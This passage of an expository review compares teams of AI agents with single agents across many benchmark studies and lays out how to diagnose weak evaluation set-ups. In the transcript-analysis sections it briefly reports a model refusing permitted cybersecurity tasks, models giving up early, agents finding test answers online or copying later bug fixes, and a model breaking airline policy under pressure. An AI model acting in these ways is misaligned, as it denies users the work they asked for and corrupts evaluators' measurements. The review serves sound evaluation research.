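Wang, Chen and colleagues included two tasks that gave no official score until the end. On one, a team of ten agents did worse than ten separate agents, and on the other it did slightly better. The researchers also found that teams had little to share on a task where almost every attempt failed, and little room to improve on one where separate agents already came close to the best known score.

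How much agents gain from sharing findings also depends on the problem. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* that a wrong password guess rules out only that guess, so sharing it only keeps other agents from repeating it. When agents are looking for a faulty combination of settings, ruling out one setting eliminates every combination that contains it. Rule-based agents behaved as this theory predicts, but language models did so only partly, because some failed to share their results or chose the same experiments as others.

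Communication between agents can reduce the variety of their answers. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, a 2026 study of agents searching for scientific laws, agents working separately produced a median of 8.5 different forms of equation per problem. The median was 7 when every agent could communicate with every other, and 2 when they were connected in a ring. However, the data did not support the idea that this loss of variety explained the differences in performance.

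### Many small teams or one large one

The ARC-AGI-3 results cover teams of at most five agents, so they don't show whether much larger teams would do better. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. Scores on all four were lower with 100 agents than with 64, and ten teams of ten always beat one team of 100. However, there were only one or two runs of the largest teams, which also saw a shortened list of forum posts.

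They explain the result with a formula for tasks that have a range of scores instead of success or failure. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ × a

where a is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1.

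One large team gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from a lucky run among several and must score higher on average to win. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win. It is less accurate when many runs fail completely or scores cluster near a limit.

On the three tasks reported, these teams did worse when one agent assigned all the work. They scored below even the agents that worked separately, because the other team members had to wait for instructions and could not see one another's findings. A lead agent probably helped in CooperBench because someone had to combine two halves of a program, whereas these tasks needed only one good solution from any agent.

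Wang, Chen and colleagues note that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do in cybersecurity. On a browser-hacking task scored from 0 to 16, the best of 100 separate agents reached 6 and the best of ten teams reached 7.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest reported team worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found a proof that the equations can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens on the problem. GPT-6 Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

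This is very strong evidence of what a team of agents can achieve. A correct proof is correct however the agents found it, so a lenient grader or a lucky score could not have inflated the result. It shows that this model, with these tools, this budget and this amount of human guidance, can solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years. An evaluator who had tested the same model with one agent and a small budget might have concluded that it could not.

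The result does not show how often such a team would succeed, because OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked the most promising. Few evaluators could afford to repeat the attempt. Willison, a software developer and blogger, estimates that the 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

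The result also does not show how much the agents' communication contributed. If each agent working alone had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, the probability that at least one of 10,000 separate agents would find it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if they exchanged no messages. It is also possible that no agent could have found the proof alone. We cannot tell which is true from the number of messages, since agents can send many that do not help.

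During the run, OpenAI also gave the agents its solution to a related problem, the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. Partway through, it replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. Staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. The winning group received this help, so staff and Codex did part of the work of sharing discoveries.

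In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 per million tokens for the team and 3.2 for the separate agents. But the team could search anywhere, and about half of its discoveries were outside the directories that the separate agents had been told to examine. Within those directories, Anthropic found that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Much of the team's apparent advantage may have come from being free to search more places.

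OpenAI reported no comparison of this kind. A single agent could not have used the same budget in the same time, because writing 130 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take about 41 years. A practical test would run 10,000 separate agents with the same model, tools, token limit and human hints, but no way to exchange messages. That would still compare only one run with one other run. Repeating the comparison many times on the Euler problem, with about 100 agents on each side, would be cheaper and more informative.

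## Single agents and teams compared under the same conditions

A team of agents usually does more computation than one agent, so a higher team score doesn't show that working as a team helped. Suppose a team spends a budget B_T and scores S_T(B_T), while a single agent spends a smaller budget B₁ and scores S₁(B₁). The team's lead is the sum of two differences:

S_T(B_T) − S₁(B₁) = [S_T(B_T) − S₁(B_T)] + [S₁(B_T) − S₁(B₁)]

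The difference in score between a team and a single agent with a smaller budget has two parts. The first is the effect of using a team when the budget stays the same, and the second is what the single agent would have gained from the larger budget. Researchers can separate them only by running the single agent with the team's budget.

### A lesson from debate

Early research on multi-agent debate often compared teams with a weak single agent. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. They adjusted the methods to use about six model calls per question.

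With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single agent that answered directly in 34 of 45 comparisons, but most of that advantage disappeared when the single agent was told to think step by step. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the direct answer scored 65.3%, the original debate method 74.7% and step-by-step reasoning 80.7%. Across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, each debate method was significantly better than step-by-step reasoning in at most 14% of cases.

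Self-consistency, which uses voting without any discussion, did better still, scoring 82.1% on MMLU. In this method, one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Its advantage over debate was clearer when both methods used a similar number of calls or tokens.

One debate method, AgentVerse, clearly beat a single agent reasoning step by step on the programming test HumanEval, scoring 85.6% to 78.1%. However, AgentVerse also ran its code and checked the result, which the single agent could not do, so the gain may come from the extra tool.

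In a fair comparison, the single agent and the team use the same model, reasoning settings and tools. Both should also receive the same questions and attached files from the same task loader, and submit answers in the same format to the same scorer. Otherwise, one side can score lower because a program failed to open an attachment or extract a correct answer. The rules for retrying after an error should also match, since each retry is another chance to succeed.

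### Which budget to match

Researchers can match budgets in several units, and the choice of unit can change the result. A limit on steps or model calls doesn't account for how much text each one uses. A limit on total tokens penalises a team whose members all read the same background. Under a spending limit, text that a provider has stored from an earlier call counts for less when the provider charges less for it.

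A time limit favours agents that work in parallel, but it can also penalise slow software. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour asked GPT-4o-mini "What is 2+2?" directly and through several frameworks. The direct call took about half a second, while the simulation framework Concordia took 30.6 seconds. A minimal program with the same basic structure as Concordia also took about half a second, so most of the delay came from Concordia's implementation.

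*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, compares single agents and teams that have the same budget of thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts.

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. Let X be everything one agent has read, M the message it writes from X, and Y the correct answer. By a result called the data processing inequality,

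I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that sees only the message cannot have more information about the answer than an agent that sees all of X. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that a model will use all the information in front of it. It also gives a single agent no advantage if the material is too long for it to read at once.

The size of the budget can also reverse the result. *PACE* (2026), which separates the effects of coordination, repeated sampling and extra thinking, re-examined Tran and Kiela's results. With 100 thinking tokens, debate led by 0.077 on a scale of 0 to 1, but that limit cut off the reasoning of both systems. Debate trailed by 0.012 at 500 tokens and by 0.023 to 0.035 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

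Agents with the same token limit may also use different amounts, because one may stop early. *MAC-Bench* (2026) gives a single agent and four team systems the same limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, depending on the task, and counts the input and output of every model call. If the single agent stops after using a tenth of its limit, a lower score may show that it needed encouragement to continue, as Fulcrum's agents did. Reporting both the limit and the actual use would show when an agent stopped early.

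A team can also benefit from a procedure that one agent could follow alone. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) includes a baseline that tests for this in customer-service tasks. In the team, one agent talks to the customer, another uses the database and a third checks company policy. In the baseline, a single agent goes through the same cycle of planning and review with the same budget. If the single agent scores as well as the team, the gain comes from the procedure rather than from using separate agents.

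### Six team designs on one model

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, built a program called BenchAgent to compare six team designs with a single agent. All seven systems used GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, coding and instruction following. The researchers ran each system three times. The table gives average results, with accuracy and relative token use calculated from the published counts.

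| Design | Correct answers (%) | Tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 1.27 times |
| One agent | 76.7 | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 4.34 times |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 1.39 times |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 0.36 times |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 0.33 times |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 0.49 times |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. The others trailed by 1.7 to 8.8 points. The first version of the study, from June 2026, weighted every benchmark equally and reported shortfalls of 2.56 to 11.29 points.

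These budgets were not matched. All the designs limited the main agent to 15 steps and its search helper to 10, but some called these agents more often than others. The three lowest-scoring teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so their scores don't show how they would do with an equal budget, but low token use doesn't explain ChatEval's poor score.

EvoAgent's lead also comes mostly from one benchmark, the reasoning test BBH, which accounts for about two-thirds of its additional correct answers. EvoAgent scored 94.6% on BBH and the single agent scored 78.3%. It did worse than the single agent on five of the ten benchmarks. If each benchmark counts equally, its lead shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.2.

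It also isn't clear that EvoAgent gained from having several agents, because it searches for better prompts for its agents and the single agent had no such search. Fu and colleagues leave separating the effects of the prompt search and the number of agents to future work. Giving the single agent an equally long prompt search would be a simple test.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval followed all the instructions in 85.3% of IFEval prompts, compared with 63.1% for the single agent, but used nearly 14 times as many tokens. On the AIME mathematics competition, the two used almost the same number of tokens, but ChatEval solved 4.4% of the problems, compared with 48.9% for the single agent. Fu and colleagues suggest checking whether individual agents' correct answers get lost when a program combines all the agents' answers. If so, a better way of combining them could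 recover many of the lost points.

The ranking also changed with the model. On GAIA with GPT-4.1, Jarvis scored 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%, and Jarvis used 28% fewer tokens. With the open model Qwen3-32B, all six teams scored below the single agent's 30.9%. Each result comes from one run of 165 questions, and Jarvis's lead of 15 questions could be due to chance.

### A much higher score under different conditions

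Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, where a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer worked as a team. The team answered 66.7% of the GAIA questions correctly and used about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. The team design may not explain this result, because Claude Code had different tools and limits and handled questions in batches, and the researchers didn't test a single agent there for comparison. They therefore report the result as a separate case study.

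The Claude Code team's scores also need an explanation, because the team did better on the hardest level (69.2%) than on the easiest (60.4%), while every BenchAgent design scored at least 22 points lower on the hardest level. The surviving records, which are incomplete, contain only three web searches. The planner read the questions from data files, and GAIA's public validation files include the answers. Before crediting the team design, an evaluator should check that the copies the agents could open did not include the answers.

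### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for the kinds of work that suit a team. Their revised study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
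- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task and reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a lead, but its other members can also message one another.

The table shows scores averaged across models. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 40% to 60% would be +50%.

| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Best team (%) | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
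|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company research) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
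| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

The small gains may be luck. On Terminal-Bench, where eight models each attempted 20 tasks, the winning design led by one task out of 160.

Judging by the logs, finance and crafting seem to have had such different results because the finance work was easier to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent could search regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. A single agent went through these sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

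The PlanCraft result shows that forcing models to divide a short task hurts performance, but not that they would choose to divide it. A lead agent allowed to do the whole task itself might have avoided most of the loss.

Across all benchmarks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. This figure is weak evidence about teams in general, because it combines large gains with large losses and depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Adding another benchmark like Finance-Agent would make the average positive.

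### How equal these budgets were

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations in total, so each member of a team could take fewer than a single agent. They report that every design used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Single agents spread these over 7.2 turns, or about 667 tokens per turn, and centralised teams over 27.7 turns, or about 173 tokens per turn. A team may therefore fail on a sequential task because no agent has enough tokens per turn to reason through it.

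Teams that communicated still used roughly three to five times as many total tokens as single agents, based on the reported success per thousand tokens. Their losses on PlanCraft are therefore hard to attribute to having too few tokens overall, but their gains on Finance-Agent may partly reflect the extra tokens. The right comparison would be a single agent with the same total.

### A proposed limit on the benefit of teams

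Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is plausible because an agent that already does well leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still uses tokens.

The statistical support is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Their regression represents saturation as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. This interaction is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not after they correct for testing 19 predictors, and they treat it as tentative when they allow for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score on its own passes both checks, but that mainly shows that teams also score higher where single agents do well.

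Other results don't fit a fixed threshold either. CooperBench's team scaffold beat a lone agent that solved more than half of the tasks, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored only 34.4%. A threshold based on the single agent's score may be a useful warning, but whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. Kim and colleagues' full model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations. These came from the same six benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how well the model would work on a new kind of task.

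### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the logs, and not the increase in wrong answers.

A more direct measure divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's. Across all the benchmarks, teams of independent agents failed an average of 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for centralised teams was 1.01. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, their estimate of error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

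The types of error are more informative. Single agents missed a fact or condition established earlier in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, misread messages or disagreed about how to divide the work in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. A lead that checks the work can therefore catch omissions, but extra communication channels introduce new coordination errors.

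Independent agents performed badly partly because Kim and colleagues defined the setup so that the agents' outputs went into a summary, with no vote or test to pick the best. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against best@k or self-consistency, which both include a way to choose.

### When the communication pattern doesn't fit

Orogat and colleagues built MAFBench, a benchmark suite whose coordination tests vary the pattern of communication while keeping the model and task fixed. The tests use networks of 4 to 100 agents, and each agent can message only its neighbours. Success in large groups ranged from above 90% to below 30%, depending on whether the communication pattern suited the task.

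Sparse networks worked well when each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours, because an agent needed to know only its neighbours' choices. When all the agents had to agree on one value, only groups in which every agent could message every other agent succeeded consistently. With 100 agents, such a group agreed in three rounds and used 2.6 million tokens. A sparse network of the same size failed despite using 10.7 million tokens over 15 rounds.

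The results are less clear for a task in which neighbours had to form pairs. With 50 agents, a hierarchy scored 80% and a fully connected group scored 24%. But the hierarchy had 13 rounds of discussion and the fully connected group had three, because the benchmark gives more rounds to networks with longer paths. Smaller fully connected groups had eight rounds. The low score may come partly from the shorter discussion. Running both patterns for 13 rounds would show how much.

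These experiments compare teams only with other teams. They show that the choice of channels can cause a poor team result, but they don't show that a team is worth using, because a single agent that could see the whole network might solve the same puzzles easily.

### A team or more reasoning

Many current models let users choose a reasoning effort, which affects how much the model thinks before it acts and gives a single agent another way to use a larger budget. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares a single agent at higher effort with a team, using two recent models to build 50 web applications from written specifications. In each team, a lead could delegate parts of the job to up to five agents at once. The score is the average share of user-interface tests that an application passed.

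| Model and effort | Set-up | Score (%) | Cost per app | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6 | $1.22 | 12.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9 | $3.07 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0 | $4.82 | 38.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4 | $8.54 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | One agent | 91.5 | $4.08 | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2 | $9.10 | 26.6 |
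| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | One agent | 89.8 | $23.77 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2 | $122 | 174.1 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents with the same model and effort. Much of the extra cost came from agents rereading their specifications and notes.

Only the medium-effort Sol team had a statistically significant gain, of 7.3 points (p = 0.005), which would remain significant after correcting for four comparisons. The agent alone already scored 77.6%, far above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expect diminishing returns. The other three results don't rule out a benefit from using a team. For Opus at maximum effort, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

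Vals AI had no result for a single Sol agent costing $3.07, the cost of the medium-effort team, but its two single-agent results allow a rough estimate. If the score rises linearly with cost between those two results, a single agent costing $3.07 would score about 83.5%. Of the team's 7.3-point gain, 5.9 points would then come from spending more and 1.4 from using a team. If each doubling of cost instead added the same number of points, the estimate would be 85.3%, slightly above the team's score. Testing a single Sol agent at an effort level between medium and maximum would provide a measurement to use in place of these estimates.

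So raising a single agent's effort may improve scores about as much as using a team for the same money, but it takes longer. The medium-effort team finished in 12 minutes, while the maximum-effort agent scored 4.1 points higher but took 38 minutes. A user with a 15-minute limit would do better with the team.

Neither option clearly improved Opus's performance. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored about as well as the Sol team at maximum effort, for less than half the cost. So switching models can be a better use of money than adding agents.

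### Do teams have little to offer?

Five of the six designs in BenchAgent lost to one agent, the average effect in Kim and colleagues' study was close to zero, and only one of Vals AI's four teams clearly gained. These results suggest that for some uses, teams are rarely worth using. On a short question that fits easily in one model's context, for example, a single agent with good instructions or several independent attempts is a better first choice than a debate.

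The general case against teams depends partly on untuned designs. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and say that tuning them could change the results. Vals AI gave both leads the same short instruction, but Sol divided the application within minutes, while Opus usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together and then delegated in successive waves. An instruction to run more of the work in parallel might have saved Opus time.

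The content of the instructions matters more than the number of roles. When Orogat and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a title such as "data scientist", its results on data-analysis tasks barely changed. Step-by-step guidance from experts raised its score on one classification task from about 65 to 95 out of 100, with or without a title. A team whose members differ only in title may therefore gain little from dividing up roles.

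But that guidance also helped an agent with no role, so tuning can raise the single agent's score too. Both sides of a comparison therefore need the same amount of tuning.

Another reason for caution is that these studies used older models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the debate study used even weaker models. In another experiment by Orogat and colleagues, the framework could not read the plans that the small model Qwen-7B wrote for 84.7% of the questions on a mathematics test. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 never made that mistake. A team of current models could therefore score higher by avoiding the formatting errors that older teams made. But a current model may also do so well alone that a team adds little, as Opus 5.5 did on the web applications. We can't tell from old results which effect is larger.

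The choice of tasks may matter most. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, point out that most comparisons use isolated reasoning problems, which give little scope for a team's supposed advantages, such as working in parallel or keeping unrelated material out of each agent's context. Finance-Agent gave more scope for these, and every team design beat the single agent there. On several long searches, agents that shared findings through a common folder also beat the same number of agents working separately.

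Even on work that divides well, adding agents eventually stops reducing the number of tokens each one uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which also studied web development, token use per agent fell until teams had about eight members and then rose. Total token use kept growing with team size. These figures measure only token use, so they don't show which team built the best applications.

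An evaluator deciding whether to use a team for a particular job could plot score against cost for a single agent and for a team, varying the single agent's reasoning effort and number of attempts, and the team's size. A second plot of score against time would show whether parallel work helps meet a deadline. The team might do better than the single agent on one plot and worse on the other.

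## How to tell a weak set-up from a weak model

A low team score can come from the models, the set-up or chance. Evaluators can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, starting with the checks that need the fewest resources. The table gives an order for these checks when the agents share a goal.

| Step | Result that points to the set-up | Result that points to the model |
|---|---|---|
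| 1. Read the transcripts | Tools fail, instructions conflict, or the scorer rejects good work | The agent has working tools and clear instructions but reasons badly |
| 2. Run each agent alone on its part | Agents succeed alone, but the merging step breaks their work | Agents fail alone, even in a good scaffold |
| 3. Give every agent all the information | The score rises, and the transcripts show lost or late messages | The score stays low, or it rises although the channel worked |
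| 4. Replace one partner with a script or a person | People also fail when they use the agents' channel | People succeed through the same channel |
| 5. Raise the budget until scores level off | The score was still rising at the old limit | The score levels off while agents keep working |
| 6. Swap the single-agent scaffold | The score depends heavily on the scaffold | The score is low in several different scaffolds |
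| 7. Tune prompts on separate tasks, then score once on held-out ones | The gain carries over to the held-out tasks | A long search brings no gain on the held-out tasks |
| 8. Repeat runs and report intervals | An improvement from another step is too large to be chance | The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useful improvement |

These steps can show that a set-up is weak more easily than that a model is, because some changes always remain untried.

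### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records an agent's instructions, messages and tool calls, and what the tools returned. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that final scores did not show. In some tests, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In another, the benchmark's instructions about when to abstain conflicted with the scaffold's instruction to return as much context as possible, and the conflict lowered accuracy. Researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

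UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tests, in which nine unnamed models attempted 71 tasks ten times each. One model refused to engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. It usually wrote its refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in its 710 attempts.

How much refusals lower the score depends on how they are spread across tasks. UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If the model refused 30% of the time at random, it would still make about seven proper attempts at each task, and the chance of it refusing all ten would be about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If it always refused the same 30% of tasks, it could not score above 70%.

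Three other models did some initial work, then declared tasks impossible, asked the user for help or stopped calling tools. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. UK AISI did not test whether a different prompt or scaffold would fix these problems, so we don't know how many more tasks the models could have solved. The refusals are evidence about how that model behaves, but not about whether it can do the tasks.

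The tasks can also be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively often. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks, including database errors, ambiguous instructions and expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they excluded those tasks, the 13 models' average chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

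These averages imply that agents passed the faulty tasks only about 1.6% of the time. The reviewers looked only for failures that should have been passes, so the review was likely to raise the score. Evaluators should also read successful runs. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to a cybersecurity test on blogs, and others that copied a bug fix from a later version of the code.

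Transcripts can also reveal a weakness in the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the corrected airline test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the rules when a customer pressed for an exception.

Language models can help with the reading, but people need to check the models' work. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the human reviewers considered faulty, and 12 that they considered sound.

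A fault that is common in failed runs did not necessarily cause the failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing success rates with and without it:

risk ratio = P(success | fault present) ÷ P(success | fault absent)

If 10 of 40 runs with a tool error succeed, compared with 30 of 60 without one, the ratio of success rates is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. This doesn't prove that the error halves the success rate, because hard tasks may cause both more tool errors and more failures. Fixing the tool and rerunning the same tasks would test the error's effect directly.

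### Testing the agents and the channel separately

An agent needs a stand-in for the rest of the task, such as a reference solution, to work alone on its part. Suppose two agents tested this way succeed at their own parts 90% and 80% of the time. If coordination caused no failures and their successes were independent, the team would succeed 72% of the time. A team score near 72% means any large improvement has to come from the individual agents. A score of 30% means more than half of the expected successes are lost when the agents work together.

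Giving every agent all the information shows how much the team loses because its members know different things. In the job-allocation task described at the start, this raised the GPT-4.1-mini team's score by only about five points, so missing information explained little of the team's difficulty with the task. A large rise could have meant either that the communication channel was poor or that the agents used a good channel poorly, and the transcripts could help show which.

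Replacing one agent with a scripted partner removes that agent's choices from the result. Yadav and colleagues used this method to find that o3 could do the work but withheld information. But a script can only follow rules written in advance, so a person is a better partner for testing open conversation. The person should use the same interface as the agents, with the same text, delays and message limits. Otherwise, the person may succeed only because they had better tools.

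### Changing the budget, scaffold and prompts

As with single agents, a team's score at one token limit can be misleading, so evaluators should vary the limit per agent separately from the team's total limit. Evaluators can learn little about the model from a score that stays flat as the limits rise if the agents stopped early or used the extra tokens to repeat themselves.

Evaluators can test the scaffold by changing the program that runs each agent while keeping the model, the division of work and the message channel the same. The effect can be large even in a test with a single agent. Zhang and colleagues report that scores on τ-bench, on a scale of 0 to 1, varied by 0.267 among the scaffolds that come with the benchmark.

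Prompt tuning comes late in the process because it is slow and can easily fit the test questions too closely. The AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist begins with experimental design, including a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. It also covers keeping test material out of tuning and allowing for differences between the tuning and test tasks. Researchers then fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and try prompting techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. They report the changes that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

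*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), also advises evaluators to record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. Readers can then judge how hard the evaluators searched for a better set-up.

*MAC-Bench* keeps its development tasks separate from its 48 test tasks. One of its team systems, Meta-Team, adapts on the development tasks and then stays fixed during the test. *MAC-Bench* describes no such adaptation for the single agent or the other three teams, so if Meta-Team does better, the adaptation may be the reason. *MAC-Bench* also ran each combination only once, with the models' thinking switched off.

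### How many runs are enough

For one run of n pass-or-fail tasks with success rate p, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With 48 tasks and a success rate of 50%, that is 14 points either way. Repeating the runs narrows the interval, but only up to a point. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ and evaluators run every task r times, the variance of the average score is

[variance of pᵢ + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / r] / n

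The first part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it. Suppose a test draws 35 tasks from a large pool, and the agents solve half of the pool's tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The margin of error is about 17 points with one run per task, 11 with ten runs, and still 10 with unlimited runs. When two set-ups attempt the same tasks, a paired test like the one suggested for CooperBench avoids much of this uncertainty.

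### Applying the steps to AgentWorld

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents in an online role-playing game. The 100 main tasks each need 3 to 20 agents with different skills. In one task, miners supply ore to a smelter, who makes iron bars for the smiths. In every round, each agent reads a description of its surroundings and calls one tool. The tools handle the details, so with a single call an agent can walk to an enemy, fight it and collect the loot. Sending a chat message also uses up the agent's turn.

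Gemini 3 Flash solved 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These are smaller models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Shu and colleagues conclude that weakness at collaboration is common among current models. Their tests of several variations with Gemini help to check that conclusion.

| Set-up | Tasks solved (%) |
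|---|---|
| Standard team, all 100 tasks | 52.0 |
| Standard team, subset of 35 tasks | 54.3 |
| One agent reads every message and coordinates | 60.0 |
| Team with 10 rounds instead of 50 | 37.1 |
| Team without the game documentation | 29.4 |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6 |
| Team without messages | 22.9 |
| Team with a plan written by people, but no messages | 17.6 |

Shu and colleagues compare the coordinator's 60.0% with the 52.0% for all 100 tasks. But several figures in that comparison, such as 22.9% and 28.6%, can't come from single runs of 100 tasks. They match whole numbers of tasks out of 35, so the coordinator's score should probably be compared with 54.3%. On that comparison, teams with the coordinator solved only two more tasks, which could be chance. Teams with the written plan solved only about two fewer. Messages clearly helped, since teams solved 19 of the 35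 tasks with them and 8 without.

The design covers part of the first step. In pilot runs with two models, the researchers sorted failures into system, task and agent errors, and revised the tasks until only agent errors remained. But an agent error can still come from the prompt. The general instructions tell agents that their goal is to explore, interact and collect resources, while the task sets a more specific objective. They also tell agents to act "rather than just describing what you plan to do", which may discourage them from sharing plans. They don't tell agents to agree on who does what.

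Every model failed on the same 27% of tasks, and the airline test suggests that the transcripts of those tasks are the best place to look for remaining faults. Shu and colleagues also found 61 communication errors in Gemini's messages. Of these, 23 were stale or redundant messages, such as a request for sticks after a teammate had finished the staff. A shared list of finished work would help show whether agents lacked a way to keep track or ignored information they had.

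The second step remains open because Shu and colleagues never tested each role separately. They could do so by, for example, giving the smelter a supply of ore. Testing one agent with every role is different, and probably an unequal comparison, because with the usual number of rounds that agent could take only a tenth as many actions as a team of ten.

The coordinator partly covers the third step, because it could read every message but could not see everything its teammates saw. Shu and colleagues did not test scripted or human partners, another scaffold, or tuned prompts. The benchmark includes 100 variants of its tasks that could be used for tuning, but each variant closely resembles its original, so an evaluator would have to use both for tuning or both for testing.

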